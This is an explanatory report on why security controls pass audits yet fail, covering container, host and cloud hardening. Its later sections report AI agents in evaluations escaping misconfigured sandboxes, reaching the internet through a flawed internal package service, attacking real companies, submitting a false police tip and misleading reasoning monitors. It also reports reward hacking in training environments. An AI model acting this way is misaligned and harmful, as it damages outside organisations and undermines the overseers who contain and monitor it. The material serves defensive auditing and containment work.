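MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), a record that NVIDIA wrote for the public catalogue of flaws, explains that the second fix changed how the toolkit handles certain compatibility libraries, which some applications need. Operators can restore the old behaviour with the setting `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container`, but doing so removes the protection. An audit of version 1.17.4 therefore also has to check this setting, which can be in the toolkit's configuration file or in the installation options of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs on Kubernetes.

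A version check can also raise false alarms. It flags hosts whose containers use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way to describe devices to container software, even though neither flaw affects those containers.

An operator's code tests can confirm that the node image installs a patched version and leaves the setting off. Testing for the flaw itself is harder because a test that reproduces the attack known in September 2024 may pass while a variant still works, and because nobody should run such an attack on a production host.

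A harmless probe can still check whether the second fix is active. After the fix, the toolkit no longer places a container's compatibility libraries in its default library directory. Testers can start an ordinary GPU container that includes those libraries and check that they are absent from the directory. They can then repeat the test on a disposable machine with the setting on, where the libraries should appear. The result shows which behaviour the node applies but doesn't prove that the fix closes every variant.

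Later advisories for the toolkit and for runc, the program that many container systems use to start containers, show other limits of version checks:

| Flaw | Published | Fixed in | What a version check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23359 (toolkit) | February 2025 | 1.17.4 | A setting can undo the fix |
| CVE-2025-52881 (runc) | November 2025 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | A separate SELinux package also needed an update |
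| CVE-2026-41579 (runc) | June 2026 | 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0 | Exposure depends on the software that calls runc |
| CVE-2026-24260 (toolkit) | July 2026 | 1.19.1 | The flaw existed before anyone could check for it |

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced the November 2025 flaw and two others, and AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions, including that of the SELinux package. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* describes the flaw as a more sophisticated variant of one from 2019, whose fix was "fairly limited". In the 2019 attack, runc wrote a container's security label, which tells the kernel what the process may access, to a dummy file, so the container ran without the right label. An auditor can check whether the label is in force by reading it from the kernel, in `/proc/<pid>/attr/current`, because the pod's definition only shows which label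 was requested.

The June 2026 flaw shows why checking one component's version may not be enough. According to an advisory on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), attackers cannot exploit the flaw under Docker, because Docker adds a read-only layer that hides the malicious part of the image. Podman and containerd, two other programs that run containers through runc, do not add this layer, so two hosts with the same version of runc can differ in exposure. When the researchers first analysed the problem, containerd's source contained code for a similar layer, but nothing called it. A reviewer who only searched for the feature could have wrongly concluded that containerd was protected.

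Linux distributions complicate the comparison further because they often add a fix to an older version without adopting the new version number. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* lists each package's status separately and marks runc as vulnerable in two Debian releases. On a Debian host, that list is a better reference than runc's own version numbers.

The July 2026 toolkit flaw is another time-of-check to time-of-use error, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates at 8.5 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.0 as the last affected version and offers no workaround other than updating. An unchanged node running 1.19.0 could pass a check for known flaws in June and fail it in July. A developer that reports a passing version check should therefore give its date and the list of flaws it covered. For workloads that run untrusted code on GPUs, it also seems wise to add a barrier that doesn't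 depend on the toolkit, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer or evaluation.

The table takes one failing case for each control and gives the result that each type of evidence would return:

| Failing case | Configuration audit | Code test | Live probe with comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network plugin does not enforce policies | **Pass:** the policy exists and selects the pods | **Pass:** the file permits no outgoing traffic | **Fail:** the evaluation pod and the comparison pod both reach the testers' server |
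| The cluster applies no seccomp filter | **Fail**, if the auditor reads the pod's definition or the kernel's status file | **Pass:** Docker applies its own filter on the build machine | **Fail:** the call succeeds in the evaluation pod and in the comparison pod |
| Tasks share a writable cache beside a read-only root | **Pass:** `readOnlyRootFilesystem` is `true` | **Pass**, unless the test also checks the mounts | **Fail:** a second pod finds the file in the cache, although the root filesystem refuses writes |
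| The webhook is set to `Ignore` | **Pass**, unless the auditor reads the webhook configuration | **Pass:** the rules refuse the look-alike image | **Pass** in production; **fail** on a copy with the engine stopped |
| The node runs toolkit 1.17.3 in late 2024 | **Pass:** the version is later than 1.16.1 | **Pass:** the node image installs a version with the first fix | **Pass:** an ordinary GPU container cannot read a test file on the host, but a comparison container with that file mounted can |

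## Worked examples from host hardening

An intruder who gains administrator access to a host can switch off most of the controls on its containers, so the host needs the same checks.

### SSH password login

Administrators usually log in to a Linux host over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login, and the most common SSH server is OpenSSH. The objective is to prevent password logins, since an attacker could guess or steal a password, and have users prove that they hold a private key instead. The setting is `PasswordAuthentication no` in the server's main configuration file, `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`.

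The OpenSSH server keeps the first value it finds for each setting, according to OpenBSD's manual page *sshd_config*, though many administrators expect a later line to override an earlier one. An `Include` line makes the server read other files at that point, in alphabetical order. Debian and Ubuntu put this line at the top of the main configuration file, so the included files take precedence over everything below it. On a Debian mailing list in 2022, a user asked the maintainers to move the line to the end so that included files could override the main file. The reply quoted the first-value rule, which means that included files already override the main file when the line is at the top.

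Launchpad's *cloud-init enables ssh password auth in an unexpected config file* (2024), a report in Ubuntu's bug tracker, shows the consequence. Installing Ubuntu Server 24.04 from its disc image created an included file, `50-cloud-init.conf`, with the single line `PasswordAuthentication yes`. Setting `PasswordAuthentication no` in the main file then had no effect. Ubuntu's developers responded by expanding the comments in the main file. The same setting can work on another system, because the OpenSSH team's own main file has no `Include` line, as Tucker (2021) pointed out in *PasswordAuthentication is no, but still accepts password*.

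An audit that searches the main file finds `no` and passes. A better audit runs `sshd -T`, which reads all the files and prints the effective configuration, according to OpenBSD's *sshd*. On the Ubuntu host it prints `passwordauthentication yes`. Even this command can mislead:

- A `Match` block can set a different value for certain users or addresses. The auditor has to name a user and an address with the `-C` option to see the value that applies to them.
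- The command reads the files as they are now, but the running server rereads them only when it restarts or receives a reload signal. Red Hat's *How to view the effective configuration of the currently running sshd* notes that `sshd -T` cannot show the running server's configuration.
- Options on the running server's command line override the files, so the auditor also needs the process list.
- A second setting, `KbdInteractiveAuthentication`, controls a login method that can also ask for a password. It is on by default.

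For the probe, a tester on another machine turns off key login in the SSH client and tries to log in to a test account with its correct password. If the control works, the client typically prints "Permission denied (publickey)". The brackets list the methods the server still offers, so seeing `password` or `keyboard-interactive` suggests that password login may still be possible. The tester first confirms the password on a spare host that allows password login, because a mistyped password would fail on any host. The tester also logs in to the same account with a key, to check that the server doesn't refuse the account altogether.

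The administrator account `root` is a poor choice for this probe. By default, OpenSSH refuses passwords for `root` even when it accepts them for other accounts, so the probe would pass on a badly configured host. Repeated attempts can also produce a false pass. Recent versions of OpenSSH temporarily refuse connections from an address after several failed logins, and a script could count that refusal as evidence that the control works.

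The repair is to put `no` in an included file whose name sorts before the others, reload the server and repeat both checks. Launchpad's *cloud-init cloud-config for ssh broken in jammy* describes the opposite problem in Ubuntu cloud images. Operators who asked for password login didn't get it, because a file's name began with 10 instead of 60 and OpenSSH read that file first.

### A firewall that Docker bypasses

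Debian and Ubuntu come with ufw, a program that manages the kernel's packet filter rules. Suppose a build machine runs an internal dashboard in a Docker container, and the objective is to stop other machines from reaching it. The setting is a ufw default that refuses all incoming connections except SSH. An engineer starts the dashboard with `docker run -p 8080:80`. According to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*, this command connects port 8080 on every address of the host to port 80 in the container.

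The command `ufw status` lists no rule that allows port 8080, so an audit of ufw passes, yet other machines can open the dashboard. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker diverts the traffic before it reaches ufw's rules. When a packet for port 8080 arrives, one of Docker's rules rewrites its destination to the container's address and port. The kernel then treats the packet as traffic to forward, not as traffic for the host. Ufw's ordinary port rules are in the `INPUT` chain, which handles only traffic for the host, so they don't apply to this packet.

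An auditor can find the open port without a probe. `docker ps` shows each container's published ports, and the auditor has to compare these with the ports that ufw allows, because neither list shows the conflict on its own.

The testers connect to port 8080 from a second machine, because a connection from the host to itself takes a different path through the packet filter and doesn't show what outsiders can reach. For comparison, they run a small program outside Docker on port 8081. The second machine should be able to reach that program only after the testers briefly allow port 8081 in ufw. If so, and if port 8080 was open throughout, ufw works for the host's own programs but Docker's traffic bypasses it. The second machine has to be inside any cloud firewall, which could otherwise block both ports and hide the fault.

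A host with several network connections needs a probe from each network. Docker gives the example of a host with the addresses 192.168.100.10 and 10.0.0.10. If the operator publishes a port only on the first address but the host forwards traffic, a machine on the second network can still reach that port by sending its packets through 10.0.0.10.

If only programs on the host need the dashboard, the operator can publish it on the local address with `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:80`. If other machines need it, the operator can restrict access in `DOCKER-USER`, a chain that Docker reserves for the operator's own rules. By the time a packet reaches that chain, its port has changed from 8080 to 80, so a rule there that refuses port 8080 doesn't block it. Turning off Docker's firewall rules is worse, because containers on Docker's usual networks then lose their route to the internet, while all their ports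 become reachable from the local network. Upgrading Docker doesn't protect the dashboard either, because the safer defaults in version 28 cover only unpublished ports.

### Kernel parameters and pending restarts

A kernel parameter changes how the running kernel behaves. For example, `kernel.dmesg_restrict = 1` stops ordinary users from reading the kernel's messages, which can include details that help an attacker exploit it. Administrators write these settings in files under `/etc/sysctl.d`. Linux loads these files at startup, or when someone runs `sysctl --system`.

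If an engineer adds `kernel.dmesg_restrict = 1` to a sysctl configuration file but neither reloads the settings nor reboots, an audit of the file passes while the kernel keeps the old value. The command `sysctl kernel.dmesg_restrict` prints the current value. To test the restriction, the tester runs `dmesg` as an ordinary user. It should fail with "Operation not permitted", and it should succeed on a spare host where the value is 0. Many systems also copy kernel messages to a log file, so the tester should try to open that file as the same user. If it opens, ordinary users can still read kernel messages even though the parameter is in force.

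An administrator can also set the value in the running kernel without writing it to a file, and the change is then lost at the next restart. The auditor therefore needs both the kernel's value, which applies now, and the file's value, which will apply after a restart.

Other software can change a parameter after Linux has loaded its configuration files. Suppose a host should not pass packets between two networks, and its file turns IP forwarding off. When Docker starts, it turns forwarding on because its containers need it, and sets the packet filter to drop forwarded packets that no rule accepts. The file audit then passes and a check of the running value fails, but the packet filter should still block a test packet sent through the host to a machine on the other network. The testers should credit the packet filter, not the parameter, with meeting the objective.

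An operator can turn this protection off with the option `ip-forward-no-drop`. Docker also adds it only when Docker itself turns forwarding on, so a host where forwarding was already on may pass traffic freely. Two hosts with identical files and running values can therefore give different results in the probe.

Security updates have a similar gap between disk and memory. Installing a new kernel puts its files on the disk, but the old kernel keeps running until the host restarts. Before then, a scanner that reads the list of installed packages reports the fix as present, while even new containers run on the old kernel. Training clusters are probably prone to this problem, because restarting a node can interrupt a run that has lasted for weeks.

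The auditor can compare the output of `uname -r`, the running kernel's version, with the newest installed version. On Ubuntu, the file `/var/run/reboot-required` also shows that a host needs a restart. Live patching changes the kernel in memory, so a host that uses it can have the fix while `uname -r` prints the old version. On these hosts, the auditor has to check the patching tool's status.

Services have the same problem, because a program that started before an update can keep the old version of a library in memory. For each process, the kernel lists the loaded files in `/proc/<pid>/maps` and marks any that an update has since removed as `(deleted)`. On Debian and Ubuntu, the needrestart tool automatically searches for processes still using old libraries.

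The auditor can read the version from the running kernel or process, then restart one host to confirm that the reading changes. This is the closest thing to a harmless probe. The auditor should also count the hosts in the scan. According to AWS's *Protecting the infrastructure (hosts)*, the Amazon Inspector vulnerability scanner can report known flaws on a virtual machine only if a separate management agent is installed and enabled there.

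### The cloud metadata address

The goal is to keep code in an evaluation container from obtaining its host's cloud credentials. According to SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*, pods on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean can reach the metadata service by default, and the service can hold the node's credentials. The permissions those credentials carry vary. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* warns that the usual role for a node in EKS, its managed Kubernetes service, effectively lets every pod on that node attach and detach network interfaces and download images from the company's registry.

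AWS has two relevant settings. The first requires a session token. In the older version of the instance metadata service, a program sends one ordinary web request and gets the data. In the newer version, described in AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*, the program first sends a `PUT` request that sets the session length, from one second to six hours. The service returns a token, and the program includes it in every later request. A request without a valid token gets a 401 error. This helps against an attacker who tricks a web server into fetching an address, because the attacker often can't make the server send a `PUT` request. It does little against code that already runs in a container and can send any request.

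The second setting, the hop limit, deals with containers. It specifies how many network steps the reply to the `PUT` request may travel. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches the host but expires before the host can forward it to a container on a separate internal network, so the container never receives a token. The limit doesn't apply to the older kind of request, so an operator needs both settings. For an ordinary container one step behind its host, the combinations work as follows:

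| Token | Hop limit | Request without a token | Request for a token | Can the container get credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 1 | Returns data | No reply arrives | Yes |
| Optional | 2 | Returns data | Returns a token | Yes |
| Required | 2 | Error 401 | Returns a token | Yes |
| Required | 1 | Error 401 | No reply arrives | No |

An audit that checks only whether tokens are required passes the configuration in the third row. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* also says that requiring tokens is not enough. This configuration is a common default. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines started from Amazon Linux 2023 images require tokens but have a hop limit of 2 so that containers can use the metadata service. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* shows that new machines get the same limit when an operator makes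 required tokens the default for an account.

The auditor can list both values for every machine with one command, `aws ec2 describe-instances`. The auditor can't rely on the account's default, because a value in a machine's launch settings overrides it and changing the default has no effect on existing machines, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*. A cluster can therefore have a correct account setting and dozens of older nodes that still accept requests without a token.

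Even the configuration in the fourth row protects only containers that are a network hop away from the host's network. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025), a security consultancy's study of Amazon's own container orchestrator, tested tasks in three network modes on a machine with tokens required and a hop limit of 1. The task could not reach the metadata service in bridge mode, where containers use an internal network on the host. It could reach the service in `host` mode, where containers share the host's network, and in `awsvpc` mode, where each task gets its own network interface. AWS recommends `awsvpc` mode for other security reasons, so a careful operator could well have chosen it. Kubernetes has a similar exception. According to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, the hop limit stops only pods that do not use host networking.

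Orchestrator settings can close some of these gaps. For `awsvpc` mode, Latacora points to the agent setting `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS` and notes that AWS's network-level firewalls cannot block the metadata address. It found no good solution for `host` mode, because the setting that blocks the metadata service also stops the task from using its own role. On Kubernetes, a network policy that blocks the address is a useful second layer if the network plugin enforces it. Disabling the metadata service entirely can break host software that relies on it.

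The probe runs inside a container that the evaluation service started. It requests a token and, if it gets one, requests the identifier of the image the machine started from, which is harmless. It should never request the credentials. It then repeats the request without a token. The same commands on the host should return the identifier, which confirms that the service is on and the commands are correct. To show that the hop limit stopped the container, the testers raise the limit to 2 on a spare machine and try again from a container there.

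A script can easily misread the result. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* warns that when the service returns an error, `curl` exits successfully unless the tester adds `-f`, so the script may store the error message as if it were a token. Testers should also distinguish a 401 error from no response. A 401 shows that the container reached the service and that only the token requirement stopped it. No credential has leaked, but the strict sub-claim that the container gets no response is false. Machines with the service's IPv6 address enabled need a second probe, to `fd00:ec2::254`.

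### Logging and runtime detection

The last objective is that the engineer on duty learns within ten minutes when an unexpected account reads the model weights on a host. The settings are a rule in Linux's audit system that watches the weights directory, a program that forwards events to a central log, and a rule in the central logging system that alerts the engineer. Some operators add runtime detection software, which watches processes on the host and reports suspicious behaviour.

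A configuration audit finds that each service is running and that `auditctl -l` lists the rule. An event can still disappear at any stage between the kernel and the engineer:

| Stage | How the event can disappear | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel records the event | Auditing is off although its service is running, or the rule names a directory that no longer holds the weights | `auditctl -s` for the first, `auditctl -l` for the second |
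| The kernel passes it to the audit service | The queue is full, so the kernel drops the event | The count of lost events in `auditctl -s` |
| The host forwards it | A certificate has expired, or the disk is full | The time of the host's newest event in the central log |
| The central rule matches it | A software update has changed the format of events | The stored event and the rule, side by side |
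| The alert reaches a person | It goes to a mailbox that nobody reads | The engineer's reply |

Testers can check all five stages at once by opening a decoy file stored among the model weights. If they get no reply, they work down the table to find where the event stopped.

When testers check an alarm for failed SSH logins, the choice of test event matters. According to OpenBSD's manual, a server with the default limit of six attempts per connection logs additional failures once there have been three, so a probe that offers one wrong key may leave no record even though logging works. A missing record can also mean that someone started the server with the option `-q`, which, according to OpenBSD, sends nothing to the system log. The log service and the forwarder would then both look healthy, but there would be no login events to forward.

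Runtime detection can also miss activity because Linux often gives programs more than one kernel interface for the same work, and a detector may not watch them all. Such a detector can still pass an audit and correctly report a test read of the decoy file, because a tester who opens the file with an ordinary command uses the most common interface. The operator should ask the vendor which interfaces the product covers on the exact kernel version in use, and ask again after each kernel upgrade. If the vendor supplies harmless test programs for the less common interfaces, the testers should run those too. An independent record, such as the storage server's access log, may reveal a read that the detector misses.

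### Causes across hosts and containers

The failures on hosts have the same few causes as those in containers, and each cause suggests a different check:

| Cause | Example on a host | Example in a container or cluster | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not loaded | The new kernel is on the disk, but the old one is running | An engineer edits the kubelet's file without restarting the kubelet | Read the value or version that is running |
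| Overridden | An included file turns SSH passwords back on | An engineer edits the registry allowlist in the cluster | Print the effective setting |
| Not enforced | The audit rule exists, but auditing is off | The network plugin ignores policies | Run a live probe with a comparison |
| Bypassed by another path | Docker's published port goes around ufw | Tasks share a writable cache beside a read-only root | Probe every known route |
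| Allows everything on failure | The audit queue fills, and file reads continue without a record | The webhook is set to `Ignore` | Stop or overload the service on a copy |
| Flawed | The detector watches only one of several kernel interfaces | The first fix to NVIDIA's toolkit was incomplete | Read advisories and run adversarial tests |
| Not applied everywhere | Older machines still accept metadata requests without a token | EKS skips policies on standalone pods | Compare the results with a full list of machines and pods |

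The same failure can have different causes that need different repairs. A node with a hop limit of 2 might have missed a change that the operator made elsewhere, or a launch setting might have overridden the account's default. The auditor should find out which before anyone repairs the node. Correcting the node is enough if it missed the change, but if a launch setting is responsible, every replacement node will start with the same fault until someone corrects the template.

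## Cases and studies of controls that were in place and failed

### Anthropic's offline evaluations

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 runs searched, in which a model got onto the internet and then into the real systems of an outside organisation.

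All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The models could therefore reach the internet without defeating any control.

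In the most serious incident, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs, extracting credentials and reaching a database that held several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

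Trying to connect from inside the environment to an outside server would have exposed the error before the first run. A configuration audit could have found it too, but only if the auditor had read the network settings in the partner's running environment. Anthropic says the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner include validating every internet path before an evaluation and monitoring the logs in real time.

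Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An open path can evidently go unused for a long time, so thousands of runs without an incident are poor evidence that an environment is sealed.

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's search for incidents was itself a check, and it missed one. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found another set of runs with internet access. In one of those runs, made in January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems, bringing the number of incidents to four. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the first search had covered transcripts in which the company believed that Claude could have obtained internet access, and had relied on an AI agent to go through them quickly. This scope was risky because the company's beliefs about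 which environments had access had already turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic then ran a much larger scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the known incidents again shows, as a comparison run would, that the method can detect incidents of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect other kinds, because the first stage could have excluded a run whose transcript contained no recognisable address.

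Other organisations' early searches deserve the same caution. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. The same post describes an ordinary configuration error that accidentally exposed a METR endpoint. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through it but failed.

### A single layer, and what Anthropic added

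In its August update on security, Anthropic acknowledged that its containment had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured test environment. When that configuration was wrong, no other control kept the model off the internet. The company said it should also have had explicit limits in the prompt, a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene while a model is working.

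Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a new set of practices, which it also follows internally. The checks on the sandbox come in this order:

1. The partner verifies the configuration before every evaluation. By default the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model's own programming interface.
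2. The model under test examines the configuration for weaknesses without trying to exploit them, which Anthropic calls static analysis.
3. The model then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner does this without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

The order is sensible because the first two steps can find a security gap before anyone asks a model to look for one. However, the published practice doesn't specify how to verify the configuration. A partner who only rereads the design would repeat the mistake behind the July incidents, so the first step should include a live probe with a comparison run. The third step is an adversarial test, and its result applies only to the model tested. A more capable model may escape from the same sandbox, so partners need to repeat the test when the model changes.

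Two other practices address the conditions that led to the models' mistakes. Partners should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent that can't complete its task often starts looking for one elsewhere. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no internet access. If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

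Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and the company found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach outside resources in evaluations run with its own sandbox tools.

In an earlier review of its training environments, during a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults included broken tasks, misconfiguration, and rewards that a model could collect by cheating. In some cases, people had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Configuration audits can fail in the same way when an auditor dismisses a correct FAIL result as a false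 alarm.

### Would the monitors have worked?

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents reported in July, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic built the live monitors in response to these incidents, so the test shows only that they handle known cases.

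One set of monitors reads a model's written reasoning after a run to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors missed the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's errors. A network log would have recorded the outside connections regardless of what the model wrote.

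Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes another incident, which came to light in October. In July, during an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, the model sent an invented tip about an unsolved killing through a police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police treated the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

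Internet access was intentional in that test, so a connectivity probe would not have revealed the gap in the instructions, but a rehearsal on a dummy website with a few forms could have. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that models had worked around websites' restrictions in internal use as well as in tests. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which is a stricter condition than having this detective control installed.

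### OpenAI's indirect path

OpenAI's July incident involved different containment, despite a superficial similarity. According to OpenAI's technical report, its research containers could not contact public package registries directly. They got software from an internal service instead, and some workloads could also view web content through a controlled cache. When an agent tried to reach the internet directly, the network blocked the attempt, so the restriction on the containers' own traffic worked as intended at that point.

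The restriction didn't adequately cover the internal package service, which the containers were allowed to use and which had a route to the outside that they lacked. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and reached the internet through it, then compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. This route falls under shared internal services in the list of routes for the evaluation cluster.

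The same checks would probably have given different results at the two companies:

| Check before the evaluation | Anthropic's partner environments | OpenAI's research containers |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit of the running environment | **Fail:** outgoing traffic is open | **Pass** on direct access, though a careful auditor would list the package service as an exception that needs its own evidence |
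| Connection attempt to the testers' own server | **Fail:** the server logs the connection | **Probably pass:** the network refuses the connection |
| Ordinary request for the package service to fetch an outside file | Unnecessary, since the direct path is open | **Uncertain:** the service might refuse an ordinary request and still contain the flaw |
| Adversarial test that includes the package service | **Fail**, almost at once | **Fail**, if the testers are as skilled and persistent as the agents were |

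A simple connectivity probe would probably have missed OpenAI's gap. A finding that the containers had no direct internet connection would have been correct, but summarizing it as "no internet access" could have done harm.

A test that repeats known attacks would not have been enough either. OpenAI had already dealt with one compromise of the package service. After the service failed on 4 July, responders took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the faults they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw. Tests for the known faults could have passed on 7 July without detecting that flaw.

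OpenAI's monitoring had worked at least in part. In May, an internal team noticed an agent with disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. The company did not detect the activity connected with the July intrusion until 19 July, eleven days after agents had regained internet access.

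A test of that alarm could have counted as a success once the engineer on duty replied. To find the weakness, the testers would have had to give the engineer a realistic case and see whether the run stopped. OpenAI has since set a rule that teams who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such an exercise can check whether teams follow this rule.

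OpenAI is also restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and this time the restrictions cover indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk workloads run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The company has removed the package service from the research containers' environment.

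Regular testing is the other main change. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to check repeatedly whether the security properties of its research environments still hold. The tests cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual controls, and the company is adding automated probes to test its detection. OpenAI says this is needed because production environments change quickly, and several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap that nobody intended. Some of this work was unfinished when OpenAI published the report, so the report is better evidence that testing has begun than that it is continuous.

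OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though this estimate was made in hindsight. Anthropic's comparable monitor failed on the Mythos 5 run, which is a reason not to make such monitoring the only backup.

### Weapon systems

Security controls were failing to protect the systems they were installed on long before AI agents existed. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed security tests that the Department of Defense had carried out on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. The testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could threaten a mission, often using fairly simple tools.

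One system restricted each user's actions by role but didn't encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password from the network and log in with them. An auditor who checked only the access rules would have found them in place.

In another case, an earlier assessment had identified 20 vulnerabilities, but the programme had corrected only one by the time of the next test. The testers took control of the system using vulnerabilities from the earlier assessment. Officials said they had identified a solution but it had not been implemented, which they blamed on a contractor's error. It took another test to show that the planned repair had not been made.

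Detection often failed for human reasons. One intrusion detection system detected the testers' activity, but its warning light was always red, so operators had started ignoring it. On other systems, the logs recorded what the testers did, but nobody read them. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing.

Many programme officials, including some whose systems had never had a security assessment, nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, based on the controls they had applied. Officials at one agency could not point to any test results and offered a list of controls instead. Others dismissed their tests as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an attacker would. The testing organisations replied that real attackers have other advantages, especially time. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined opponent could spend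 months or years on it.

GAO chose the nine programmes deliberately and did not treat them as representative. It left out many details for secrecy, and it looked mainly at systems still in development, whose faults the programmes could have corrected before field use. The study is good evidence that people can be confident in a system because of its list of controls even though it is easy to compromise, but it does not measure how often controls fail.

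### Equifax's blind inspection device

In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of nearly 150 million people from Equifax, a US credit reporting company. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate to inspect encrypted connections. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through without inspection, much as an admission webhook set to `Ignore` lets requests through unchecked when the call to it fails.

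According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, gives 19 months. Adding the length of the breach, about two and a half months, to GAO's figure doesn't reconcile the two. On either account, the device had not been inspecting encrypted traffic for about ten months or longer before the attackers arrived.

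The committee's staff also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. A list of certificates sorted by expiry date would have revealed the problem with almost no effort. Testing the alarm by sending a harmless marked file out over an encrypted connection would also have revealed it.

Equifax eventually found the intrusion through a routine check of its systems' operating status and configuration. When administrators replaced the certificate, inspection resumed and they saw the suspicious traffic. GAO reports that about a week after receiving a public warning, Equifax had scanned its network for the flaw the attackers used, but the scan missed the vulnerable website.

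### Do organisations with more controls have fewer breaches?

Cases like these are a biased sample because organisations rarely publish incident reports about controls that worked. To learn whether controls help on average, researchers compare organisations that have them with organisations that don't.

Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies that relate security measures to real incidents, including work based on insurers' data. The better-supported measures included reducing what attackers can reach from the internet, installing patches quickly, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An auditor can check all three, at least in part, from settings and version numbers.

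In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with records of cyber incidents. Organisations that reported using hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to have had an incident than those that didn't, the largest difference for any control in the study. The ratio for multifactor authentication was only 1.4, even among organisations that required it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. The broker found that it worked only with coverage that broad, which fits the many cases in which a control fails on machines that someone left out.

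The figure of 5.58 may overstate how much hardening its machines would cut a given company's risk, because the companies reported their own answers and a company that hardens its machines probably also patches faster and employs better engineers. A naive comparison can also make a useful control look harmful, because large companies tend to have more controls and attract more attacks, and companies often buy controls because of a recent breach. An experiment that assigned controls at random would avoid these problems, but few companies would agree to go without a firewall.

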